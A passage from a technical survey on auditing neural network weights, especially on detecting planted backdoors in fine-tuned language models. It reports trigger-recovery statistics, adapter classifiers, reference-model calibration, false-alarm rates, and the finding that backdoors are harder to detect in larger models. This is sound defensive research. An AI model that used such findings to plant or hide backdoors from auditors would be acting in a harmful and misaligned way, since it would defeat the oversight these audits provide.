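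SITH also gave sensible descriptions of weight differences. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets or birds, then took the SVD of the change in each head's value-output map. A language model judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the new subject, and the descriptions of the flower model's strongest directions included "alpine flowers". This is encouraging for an auditor who has a base model to compare against, but these were ordinary fine-tunes with nothing hidden in them.

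Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free, but it does not meet the strict definition of a weight-only audit because it involves running the model. It runs CLIP's text encoder on every phrase in the concept collection and subtracts an average image embedding computed from a public dataset of captioned images. Both steps use public material and seem reasonable for most purposes.

The descriptions also depend on a dictionary that fits the component. In CLIP, the last layer writes almost directly into a space shared with text. The descriptions were less accurate and less coherent in earlier layers, and slightly less accurate for the directions that heads read from. A head deep inside a language model may write information that only another head can use, and this information may not correspond to any list of words. The method does not yet cover queries and keys.

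### Finding components with data

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use data from the start. Their method splits every weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Unlike singular vectors, these directions can overlap, and the pieces can outnumber the matrix's dimensions, which suits a network that uses superposition.

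Whether a piece is good depends on how the model behaves on text. For every token, a separate network predicts each piece's causal importance, from 0 if the model does not need the piece to 1 if it does. Training then scales each piece by a number between its causal importance and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the model's output. Some of these numbers are random, and an adversary chooses others to maximise that change. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces small.

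A piece with an importance of 0 should therefore be removable in any combination with other unimportant pieces. For example, if two pieces cancel each other out, removing either one alone has an effect even though removing both has none, so both count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available, and an average of 205 were important on any one token. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. Keeping all the pieces gave 2.72, scaling the unimportant ones at random gave 2.84, and removing everything with an importance of 0.5 or less gave 3.02. The original model had reached an error of 3.02 after 8% of its training compute, so the discarded pieces were still useful.

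The decomposition withstood a weak adversary but not a strong one. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 25.3 after 160 steps. The label "unimportant" is therefore only approximate, though the researchers do not think complete robustness is desirable.

### Behaviours spread across heads

The decomposition revealed structure that clustering whole heads would probably miss. One head in the second layer attends mainly to the previous token, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece that span several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece had little effect.

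Data also help interpret the weights of a query piece in the same layer that responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Its weights interact strongly with two key pieces, one for "it" and the other mainly for "there", which suggests that the model is detecting phrases such as "it is" and "there are".

Even this reading needed one fact from the data, the sign of a typical activation. The weights alone do not determine it because u and v, like singular vectors, can change sign together. Bushnaq and colleagues took the sign from the average activation on text. Without it, they could not have said whether a match between the query and the key usually raises or lowers attention.

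Running the model also showed that the query piece usually affects the output only when the sentence contains "it", "there" or a related word, even though the piece responds as strongly to the verb in "she is" as in "there is". A name based only on what the piece responds to would have been too broad.

Even with data, naming was not fully automatic. The automatic labels seem to have missed that two query pieces are active mainly just after the start of a sequence.

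### Weighting similarity by what the model uses

Yamagiwa and colleagues' projection kernel counts every direction in a head's subspace equally. When Bushnaq and colleagues compare heads, they give more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. They argue that similarity matters little in directions where the data do not vary or do not exist.

Depending on the activations, the same weights can describe two heads that read nearly the same information or two that have almost nothing in common. Suppose one head reads from the first and second axes of the stream, and another reads from the first and third. The heads share one of their two directions, so their affinity is 0.71. We can account for the data by scaling each axis by the variance of the activations along it, then taking the cosine between the scaled projectors. If the variance is 100 along the shared axis and 1 along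 the others, the cosine is above 0.999. If the variance along the shared axis is instead 0.01, the cosine is 0.0001.

In the layer with the previous-token behaviour, the weighted comparison suggested that the heads involved mostly read different information, since the similarity between what they read was close to or slightly below that of random matrices with the same weighting. The subspaces they wrote to were slightly more similar than random ones. Two of the heads had unweighted value-output matrices that were more alike than expected by chance, but the weighted comparison suggested that these heads write to quite different subspaces. These effects were small and came from one layer of a small model, so they do not show how often the two approaches would disagree.

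An auditor could partly estimate the variance without data, because token embeddings and earlier components' output vectors show which directions the stream could vary along. They do not show how often the model uses each direction, which was also the difficulty with the weights that Turner and colleagues classed as interference.

### Grouping components by when they are active

Data also allow components to be grouped by when they are active, even if their weights look unrelated. To see which components might interact inside an MLP, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply a measure of how much two components connect to the same neurons by a measure of how often both are important and strongly active on the same token. Two components could share every neuron but never interact because one is used for French and the other for computer code. Clustering by activity would separate them even though clustering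 by weights would group them together.

Activity alone can mislead in the opposite direction, because the two pieces behind the previous-token behaviour are important on more than 96% of tokens and so are active alongside almost every other piece. Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to cluster pieces into larger components, but rarely used it because most pieces were interpretable on their own.

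Another approach is to look for subspaces in the activations. According to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Huang and Hahn's neighbour distance minimisation learns a rotation that divides the activation space into separate subspaces, chosen so that activations in each one lie close to their nearest neighbours across a large body of text. This makes sense if each subspace holds one kind of information, because activations that agree on, say, the language of the text would then nearly coincide in one subspace, however much they differed in the others.

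These subspaces come from a rotation, so they are perpendicular and their dimensions add up to at most the dimension of the stream. The method therefore avoids the overlaps that make subspace clustering hard, but it cannot give every component its own subspace if the network has more components than will fit. The subspaces describe what the model represents, so an auditor would still have to find the weights that read from and write to them.

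### Whether data are necessary

The methods differ in where they first need data.

| Method | Models tested | Finding components | Naming them | Confirming the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | Weights | Weights and example text | Running the model on invented sentences and ordinary text |
| SITH | CLIP image models | Weights | Weights, phrases run through the text encoder and an average image embedding | Running the model on images |
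| Parameter decomposition | 67-million-parameter language model | Weights and text | Text | Running the model on text |

Candidate components can be found without data. ROTATE and SITH both found directions from the weights that did better than chance in later tests, and both methods did at least as well as the data-based methods they were compared with. However, they searched within single neurons and single heads, and the evidence for components that span several heads comes from a method that used data throughout.

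Naming a component from its weights seems possible where the component connects closely to a vocabulary. The evidence is strongest for the last few layers of CLIP, with the small exceptions already described. It is less certain for language models, because the descriptions that passed ROTATE's tests also relied on example text. Neither method offers a way to name components that process positions or pass signals between layers.

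In every case, confirming the descriptions required running the model, though not always on representative data. ROTATE's main test used sentences invented from the descriptions, and an auditor could write such sentences without knowing anything about the training set. An auditor could also confirm a few narrow claims by arithmetic, such as how much a neuron's output vector directly raises one token's score. But later layers may cancel that effect, and the calculation does not show whether any realistic input activates the neuron.

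An auditor could name a cluster of neurons by running ROTATE on each member and checking whether the names agree more closely than those of random groups from the same layer. Closer agreement would be evidence, from the weights alone, that the cluster is related to function. Naming the cluster's shared subspace directly would be harder, because any rotation within the subspace gives an equally valid set of directions to describe.

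Methods that use data also have limitations. Gentile and colleagues point out that an activation-based method can mislabel a head if the images contain no examples of what the head detects. Descriptions from ROTATE's channels were better than those from a leading activation-based method in 63% to 69% of comparisons on moderately strong activations, probably because the other method drew mainly on the most extreme examples.

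This problem would be worse for a component that the model uses only after a secret trigger. If the trigger never appeared in the text, nothing would lead parameter decomposition to mark that component as important on any token. Its weights could end up in the part of each matrix that the method treats as safe to remove, and an auditor who looked only at the named components would miss them.

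## Tests on models with planted backdoors

A researcher who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and the behaviour it switches on, and so can check an audit's answer exactly. Several studies have tested weight-based audits this way, but none used subspace clustering. They looked for unusual norms, singular values or other statistics, or trained a model to recognise them. Their results show what signal the weights hold, but not whether clustering would find it.

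### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method comes closest to what an auditor would want, because it names part of the trigger phrase. It assumes that a model trained to react to a token must have changed the matrices that read that token. The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's, where both models come from the same base. For each token k and layer l, the method then computes:

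σₗ(k) = average over matrices M of ‖ΔW_M xₗ(k)‖

ΔW_M is the difference in matrix M, and xₗ(k) is the vector that reaches layer l when k is the last token of the input. Khilar runs the trusted base model on each token after each of five short openings, such as "In the year", and averages the resulting vectors to get xₗ(k). The token's original embedding would be the right vector only at the first layer, because each layer changes the vector before it reaches the next.

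The method scores the attention matrices (Q, K and V) and the MLP's input matrices separately in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so each token gets ten scores. These scores are almost useless on their own because most of what σ measures comes from the base model, whose geometry makes every fine-tune act strongly on largely the same tokens. When Khilar ranked all tokens by σ in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78.

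To correct for this, Khilar takes five more clean fine-tunes, computes σ for the difference between each of the ten possible pairs, and converts the suspect's score to a standard score:

zₗ(k) = (σₗ(k) − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

Suppose one token has a raw score of 9, but clean pairs average 8.8 for it with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standard score is 0.4. A token with a raw score of 3, a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a standard score of 10 and ranks higher. The method ranks each token by the highest of its ten standard scores and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. In three designs that Khilar tested both ways, the method found the trigger every time with this calibration and never without it.

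Khilar committed to the statistic in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases in eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium, which have about 360 million parameters each. In all 14, the top token was a piece of the trigger, such as "ledger" for "Quartz ledger:". The method also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar leaves out of the count because that model learned the underlying task poorly. The method needs no examples of backdoored models. However, the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, all trained into the same task.

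The test's design also makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Khilar added decoy phrases that share words with the trigger but lead to honest answers to the training data. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Each word of the trigger appears in three of the six phrases, while every other word appears in only one. A method that only found the most common new word would also have returned part of the trigger.

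Earlier experiments suggest that this explains some of the signal but not all of it. In six designs, the method found a trigger word every time when the clean models had seen no added phrases. When the reference model had seen such phrases, the method found a trigger word four times and returned a decoy word twice. Another trigger was "Zenith protocol:". By raw score relative to the base model, the word "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers, and 18,686th in a clean fine-tune without those phrases.

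### A trace of the backdoor, not its mechanism

When Khilar reset the scanned weights, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The reset covered only some of the matrices that fine-tuning had changed, and the changes in the others were evidently enough to keep the backdoor working. In three models, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers to stop it.

In one Qwen model, a piece of the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. The changes in the scanned weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the backdoor. They correlate with it, probably because training adjusts many of the matrices that read the trigger, whether or not the final behaviour depends on them.

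*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a similar mismatch. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a model, and backdoored them to answer "benign" when a trigger is present. The backdoored adapters had larger updates than clean ones, with the largest increase, 2.9%, in the MLP's gate matrix and an increase of only 1.9% in its output matrix.

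Lelle then ran one backdoored adapter while replacing the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter. At best, replacing the gate outputs reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 10%, replacing the MLP's outputs reduced it to 3%, and replacing the attention values reduced it to 47%. The matrix that changed most was therefore not the one whose replacement reduced the success rate most, although the experiment covered only one pair of adapters and 30 prompts.

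A correlate can still be useful. When Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts in six designs, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 100% to 5%. But developers can defeat some of these methods if they know which test an auditor will use.

### Telling backdoored models from clean ones

Four 2026 studies, including Lelle's, address the easier question of whether a model contains a backdoor at all. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026) also study adapters. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (*Weight Oracles*, 2026) train a language model to read the weights of tiny transformers. Bulut (*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, 2026) gives an existing language model a one-page summary of what fine-tuning changed. The table shows each study's main result.

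| Study | Models examined | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Use of known backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters | 50 of 50 for each model | 0 of 50 for each model | 100 per base model, for training |
| Lelle | Adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | The same 30, to choose the statistic |
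| Kabra and colleagues | Transformers with about 2,000 parameters | 94% | 20% | None in training |
| Bulut | Full fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | Only while designing the summary |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of the query, key, value and output updates in one layer. The five are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (low when a few directions dominate) and the kurtosis of the update's entries. A logistic regression trained on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters combines the 20 numbers, and each base model needs its own regression.

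The classifier scored perfectly, with no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The study names the datasets used to train the benign adapters but not those used for the backdoored ones, so the classifier might have learned partly to recognise the training data.

Lelle gives each adapter a single score. For every matrix that the adapter changes, the method divides the Frobenius norm of the update by the square root of the matrix's number of entries. The score is the standard deviation of the results across all 196 matrices. Every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, but the gap between the two groups was only about 1% of the score and about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters. Since the threshold is the highest of the four clean scores, a fifth clean adapter would have a one-in-five chance of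 exceeding it.

The two adapter studies disagree about whether a backdoor concentrates in a few directions, which matters for subspace methods. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration and entropy were fairly informative and norms only weakly informative. Lelle found that norms separated backdoored adapters from clean ones, while measures of concentration did little better than chance, and rejected the idea that the backdoor appears as one dominant singular direction.

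The training may explain the difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues changed only the attention matrices of one layer, and their backdoor produced the word "HACKED". A fixed, unusual word could easily show up as one strong output direction. In their Llama adapters, the strongest direction of the output update pointed more towards forms of that word as the share of poisoned training data rose from 1% to 5%. Lelle's adapters changed every layer, and their backdoor only switched between two labels that the clean adapters also used. Subspace methods might therefore work for some backdoors and fail for others.

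### Language models that read weights

Kabra and colleagues wanted a detector that could recognise backdoors without having seen any. They fed the weight matrices of about 4,400 tiny transformers row by row into Qwen 2.5 3B and trained it to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons or unusually strong value and output matrices. Some of the networks had deliberate faults, but none had a backdoor. They then used the answers to 13 of these questions to compute an anomaly score for each new network.

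The ROC area was 0.93 for the standard type of backdoor and 0.81 across a mixture of four types, including some built to be hard to detect. Across the individual types, the trained reader scored between 0.74 and 0.89, and the best simple statistic between 0.45 and 0.93. The reader was therefore more dependable when the type of backdoor was unknown, although the simple statistic was better on the type it suited.

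These results required less generalization from the training data than they might seem to, because one of the training faults was close to a backdoor. In that fault, a network had learned to give a certain class whenever a certain token appeared. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and say that the reader detects statistical correlates. They did not test whether a small ordinary classifier trained on the same faults would do as well. Most importantly, the method reads every weight, so applying it directly to a full-sized model would take far too much computation.

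Bulut avoids that problem by summarising the weight difference before a language model sees it. The main backdoor makes Gemma 3 270M write code that sends web requests to the wrong host, for instance by replacing an address ending in ".test" with one ending in ".invalid". A script compares the fine-tuned model with its base and writes a page with two tables. A language model then reads the page, six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and decides whether the fine-tuning did anything else that affects security.

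For the first table, the script computes the SVD of the change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream and lists the tokens that best match the 16 strongest output directions. This table alone often missed the rule. In three models used to develop the method, the 16 directions typically held only 15% to 19% of the squared norm of the change in an MLP's output matrix. Both "test" and "invalid" appeared in these directions in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models. A subspace method that kept only the strongest directions could miss a backdoor in a full fine-tune for the same reason.

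The second table uses the whole change in the last layer's MLP. The script feeds the embeddings of single tokens from the example answers into the old and new versions of that MLP and lists the tokens that the new version raises most. In one backdoored model, the row for "test" listed "invalid" first, and none of 22 clean fine-tunes raised "invalid" in that row. The script evaluates only this component and runs no text through either model.

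The language model used this evidence. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models after Bulut removed the rows that revealed the rule, but still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. It flagged only one when the description said the redirect was intended. An auditor can find a change of host in the weights, but needs other information to tell whether the customer asked for it.

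As a control, Bulut also trained clean models that were fine-tuned as narrowly as the backdoored ones but had no hidden rule. Their answers contained ".invalid" addresses as often as the backdoored models' answers, but only where the task asked for them. The language model flagged 2 of 320 in one version of this control and 3 of 320 in another. But the word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of the 736 pages for such models, so the language model rarely had to tell a harmless use from a harmful one. The low error rate mainly shows that the script responds more to a learned substitution than to familiar words, which is encouraging given the doubt about Khilar's decoys.

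A harder control is a harmless rule that also has a hidden trigger. In a small experiment with two harmful and two harmless kinds of rule, only 29 of 64 fine-tunes learned the intended rule. The language model flagged 2 of the 16 harmful ones, too few to show whether it could tell them from the harmless ones.

The method's success also depended on the type of change. The language model found 14 of 16 redirects to a different ending, 11 of 16 to a look-alike address, 6 of 15 cases where the code sent an extra request, and none of 12 one-character changes. It found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. On the same pages, a short script with fixed rules had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, against 92.8% for the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

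A test that ran both models on the six example tasks did at least as well and took little compute. It listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model made more likely. Given this list, the same language model identified 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The example tasks did not need to contain the trigger, so the backdoor had presumably affected the model's ordinary predictions slightly.

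### Why an audit needs a reference

In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, a language model received the weights of two fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored, and could write its own code to analyse them. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, without a clean one for comparison, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so little that they still mostly reflect the base model. In Khilar's experiments, the changes from a clean fine-tune were about 0.1% of the size of the original matrices. If a head's output matrix in GPT-2 small has singular values like those of a random matrix, then by Wedin's theorem a change of that size would turn the head's output subspace by about 1 degree at most. Clustering the fine-tuned model's heads would then give almost the same groups as clustering the base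 model's heads. This fits a 2025 study's finding that fine-tuning left weight clusters unchanged.

Subtracting the base weights removes this problem, but clustering the resulting weight differences could recover structure that fine-tunes share and that is unrelated to a backdoor. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that many fine-tunes share a low-dimensional subspace, and Khilar's correlation of 0.78 between clean fine-tunes also suggests shared structure. An auditor would therefore need several clean fine-tunes as well as the base model, to learn which directions usually change.

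The base model can also dominate comparisons between adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters by averaging their five statistics over each one. The average cosine similarity was 0.32 between adapters for the same base model and −0.15 between adapters for different base models. Within each pair of base models, two benign adapters or two backdoored ones were still more alike than one of each. But clustering all the adapters together would probably have separated them by base model first.

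Using a reference model also improved detection in some tests from TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a method from the programme that uses individual weights as inputs to a logistic regression. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the method's results on several sets of models. Subtracting a reference model raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 for one set of object detectors. It made no difference for two sets of game-playing agents. On another set of object detectors, the method was close to chance with or without the reference, although a different method reached 0.93.

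Like most of the programme's weight-based detectors, this detector learned from labelled examples, with between 120 and 288 models per set. It performed poorly on some models trained separately from random weights, because their neurons need not be in the same order. Sorting the values in each matrix before comparing them raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting did not improve results for models fine-tuned from a common starting point.

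Some backdoors can be detected without a reference model. If a trigger makes an image classifier assign every image to one class, the final layer often has unusually large positive weights for that class. An auditor can add up the weights for each class and look for an outlier. But Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation differs between architectures and datasets, so a collection of clean and backdoored networks helps to set the threshold. The test also works only if the backdoor has a single target class, and a language model's backdoor may not have one.

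Khilar's clean reference fine-tunes did not have to be trained on the same task as the suspect, but differences in training settings could cause false alarms. When Khilar used the highest score among the clean reference models as the threshold for detecting backdoors, 2 of 6 other clean models crossed it, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors in that test.

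### Detection in larger models

Khilar cites evidence, originally measured by Lelle, that weight-based detection weakens as models grow. The statistic that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a ROC area of only about 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters. None of the other 18 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The best one detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

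The backdoor's effect on the statistic shrank from about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model to about a quarter of it in the larger one. In the larger model, the random seed, which set the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, affected scores more than the backdoor did. Some of the 19 backdoors barely worked, which may have made the method look worse. But adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had the same average score as clean adapters, even though their backdoor worked on 96% of triggered prompts. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples than the smaller one.

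Factors other than model size may also explain the result. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the same statistic had a ROC area of 0.56, while several others separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. That test had only three adapters of each kind, so even a statistic unrelated to backdoors would have a 1 in 20 chance of separating them perfectly in the expected direction, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. Adapter rank also mattered. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Each new base model or training set-up may therefore need fresh calibration, whatever the model's size.

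Other results do not show a steady decline with size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, though they used far more labelled adapters than Lelle had. Bulut's method caught all 9 backdoored fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B and flagged none of 27 clean ones, but Bulut calls this only a first check. Khilar ran the calibrated method only on models with up to half a billion parameters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raw scores ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, but they had also failed on some smaller models.

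TrojAI reached broader conclusions. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on smaller models with references available, and that its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". They explain that a larger model has more room to hide a backdoor, which makes the backdoor's effect on overall statistics too small to notice. They also found that backdoors were easier to hide in networks with far more parameters than a simple task requires. The programme varied tasks, architectures and triggers as well as model sizes, so its conclusion rests more on wide experience than on a measurement of size alone. It did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

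Methods that ran the model held up better. In TrojAI, searching for an input that set off the backdoor was the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Lelle's behavioural test added various phrases to prompts and checked whether any of them changed the adapter's answers unusually often. With the threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it flagged all six backdoored 7-billion-parameter adapters tested and passed the one clean adapter. But some of the phrases resembled the trigger, and without them the test missed some weaker backdoors on the smaller model.

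## What a weight-only audit could report

An audit report could contain anything from a description of the weights to a guarantee that the model is safe. The table lists five kinds of statement, from weakest to strongest.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | Whether that evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Map of related parts | Clusters that match function better than a grouping by layer | Partly, for similar pairs of heads but not for clusters |
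| List of parts that changed | A trusted base model, and clean fine-tunes to show which changes are unusual | Yes for the changes, less so for which ones are unusual |
| Lead for further testing | Detection and false-alarm rates on similar models | For some backdoors in small models, but not from clustering |
| Identified harmful component | Proof that the component causes the behaviour, and a reason to call it harmful | Not from weights alone |
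| Certificate of absence | A guarantee that covers every behaviour the network could hide | No |

### Maps and lists of changes

The safest claims in a map of related parts are geometric. Anyone with the weights can check whether six attention heads read their keys from similar parts of the residual stream. Saying that those heads do the same job is a prediction about function, and most of the evidence for such predictions comes from induction heads. The map could help someone decide which heads to study together, but it cannot show whether any part of the model is harmful.

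A list of changes is exact if the auditor trusts the base model. But full fine-tuning alters nearly every matrix, so the auditor has to pick out the unusual changes, and their size can be a poor guide. Bulut scored how far the most unusual token promotion in each model's summary departed from 22 clean fine-tunes. In the 270-million-parameter model, the scores ran from 5.3 to 12.6 for backdoored models and from 4.4 to 12.8 for clean ones. The word that the change promoted, and where it was promoted, revealed the backdoor. A useful list would therefore describe what each change does, as far as this can be determined from the weights.

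### False alarms among pairs of heads

Suppose an auditor compares every pair of heads and flags those that score more than three standard deviations above the average for unrelated heads. If the scores of unrelated pairs follow a normal distribution, each pair has a probability of 0.00135 of crossing that threshold. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so the auditor would flag about 14 by chance. A model with 64 layers of 64 heads has 4,096 heads and about 8.4 million pairs, so the auditor would flag about 11,000 by chance. Testing query, key, value and output subspaces separately would multiply the number of chance flags by four in both models.

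Pairs that share a head are not independent. This does not change the average number of false alarms, but false alarms may occur in clumps because one unusual head can affect all 143 of its pairs.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, the auditor would need a threshold of 4.4 standard deviations for 10,296 pairs and 5.7 for 8.4 million. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a list of leads, where one wrong entry does little harm. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. If the auditor accepts a share of 10% and flags 100 of the 10,296 pairs, the weakest of them must have a p-value of at most 100 × 0.1 / 10,296, or about 0.001, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations.

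Both corrections fail if the null distribution, the assumed spread of scores for unrelated pairs, is wrong. With random subspaces as the null, the Bonferroni threshold for GPT-2 small is a projection kernel of about 5.8, well below the average of 7.65 for pairs of trained heads.

### Choosing a better null model

Trained networks provide a better null model. An auditor could compare the overlap between two heads with the overlap between other pairs at similar depths, or with overlaps in copies of the model trained from different random initializations. An overlap that appears in every copy is probably a normal result of training. However, independent copies of a large model are expensive to train, and their heads may not correspond one to one.

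For a fine-tuned model, the natural comparison is a set of clean fine-tunes. Khilar takes the highest score over all the scanned parts of a suspect model, and does the same for every pair of clean models. Comparing these highest scores accounts for the number of parts searched without assuming that the parts are independent. An auditor could treat the most similar pair of heads in the same way. If a clean suspect is otherwise similar to 19 clean reference models, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires 19 reference models, and 1% requires 99.

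More elaborate corrections can remove the signal along with the noise. Khilar tried dividing each part's score by the highest score that a clean model produced there. This reduced the number of ordinary backdoors identified from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, because the parts that fine-tuning changes most tend to have both the strongest signal and the most noise. The divisor was also unreliable, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models.

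A null model may not carry over to other models either. Bulut set a threshold for a simple rule-based detector on the 270-million-parameter model, and the detector then flagged 17 of 27 clean billion-parameter models. *SecurityNet* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse, a widely used backdoor detector that runs the model, flagged 20.9% of a set of public image classifiers trained on small colour photographs. This was far above the false-alarm rate in the detector's original tests. An auditor therefore needs clean models from many sources, including models with narrow but harmless changes.

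### When backdoors are rare

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models on a public website have backdoors, and a test catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The test would flag 9 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

Bulut's method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. At those rates, if 1 in 1,000 audited models were backdoored, about 4% of the flagged models would be backdoored. That share would fall to about 2% if the false-alarm rate were 4.1%, the highest rate consistent with Bulut's data at 95% confidence. Both figures assume that every backdoor is of the kind the method detects best.

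For half of the flagged models to have a backdoor, the 90% test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a researcher would have to test about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

Even the original test could be worth running as a first step, since it reduces 10,000 models to about 109 and misses only one backdoor. A second test with the same error rates, if its errors were independent of the first test's, would leave about eight backdoored models and one clean one.

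Repeating the first test would not have this effect. When Bulut resubmitted 31 of the weight summaries, the language model gave the same verdict every time. When the description of the intended fine-tuning changed, it still flagged five of the seven clean models it had wrongly flagged before. The second test needs different evidence, such as the model's behaviour. Bulut's weight summary and the behavioural check, which ran the model on six example tasks, both led to a flag for 39 of the 47 backdoored models. The behavioural check wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean models. If the two methods' false alarms are independent, which Bulut did not test, about 86% of the website's models flagged by both methods would have a backdoor.

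The probability that a flagged model contains a backdoor also depends on the auditor's prior suspicion. If an auditor has other reasons to think a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, a flag from the 90% test raises that probability to 91%.

### From a lead to a harmful component

After finding a likely trigger token from the weights, Khilar edited the matrices in the first six layers so that they no longer responded to that token's direction. Across 17 backdoored models, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 100% to 14%. In 14 of the models, the edit almost eliminated the backdoor with little effect on accuracy or general language prediction.

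This is fairly good evidence that the token matters, but it does not identify the component that makes the model agree with wrong answers. Editing out a random token also reduced the success rate, to 65%, so part of the effect is not specific to the trigger. Khilar also had to run the models to measure these effects.

An auditor would then have to show that the behaviour is harmful, which depends on what the model is for. Bulut's language model could usually take this into account. It judged each backdoored model under three descriptions: one that allowed no redirect, one that allowed the backdoor's redirect and one that allowed a different redirect. All three verdicts were correct for 39 of the 47 models.

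### Why a clean result is not a certificate

The better a test detects a given kind of backdoor, the more a negative result lowers the probability that one is present. If a model has a one in ten chance of containing a backdoor, a negative result from the 90% test lowers the probability to about 1%. But Bulut's method flagged none of the adapters, backdoored or clean, so a negative result for an adapter would leave the probability at one in ten.

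Cryptographic results, such as those in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), show that some networks can be deliberately constructed so that an auditor cannot certify that they have no backdoor, even with access to every weight.

Behaviour that an attacker installs by ordinary fine-tuning may be easier to find. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the attacker's training procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger just as well. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both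 worked and resisted reconstruction.

This is of limited help to a weight-only auditor, because the defender needs inputs already labelled as triggering the backdoor or not, and an auditor starting from the weights has none. The central proof relies on training a new model and does not use the suspect model's weights. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves results only about reconstruction. The argument is a reason to keep looking for traces of fine-tuning, but it does not show that any particular weight-based test will find them.

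A safety certificate would have to cover accidental weaknesses as well as planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these like planted triggers.

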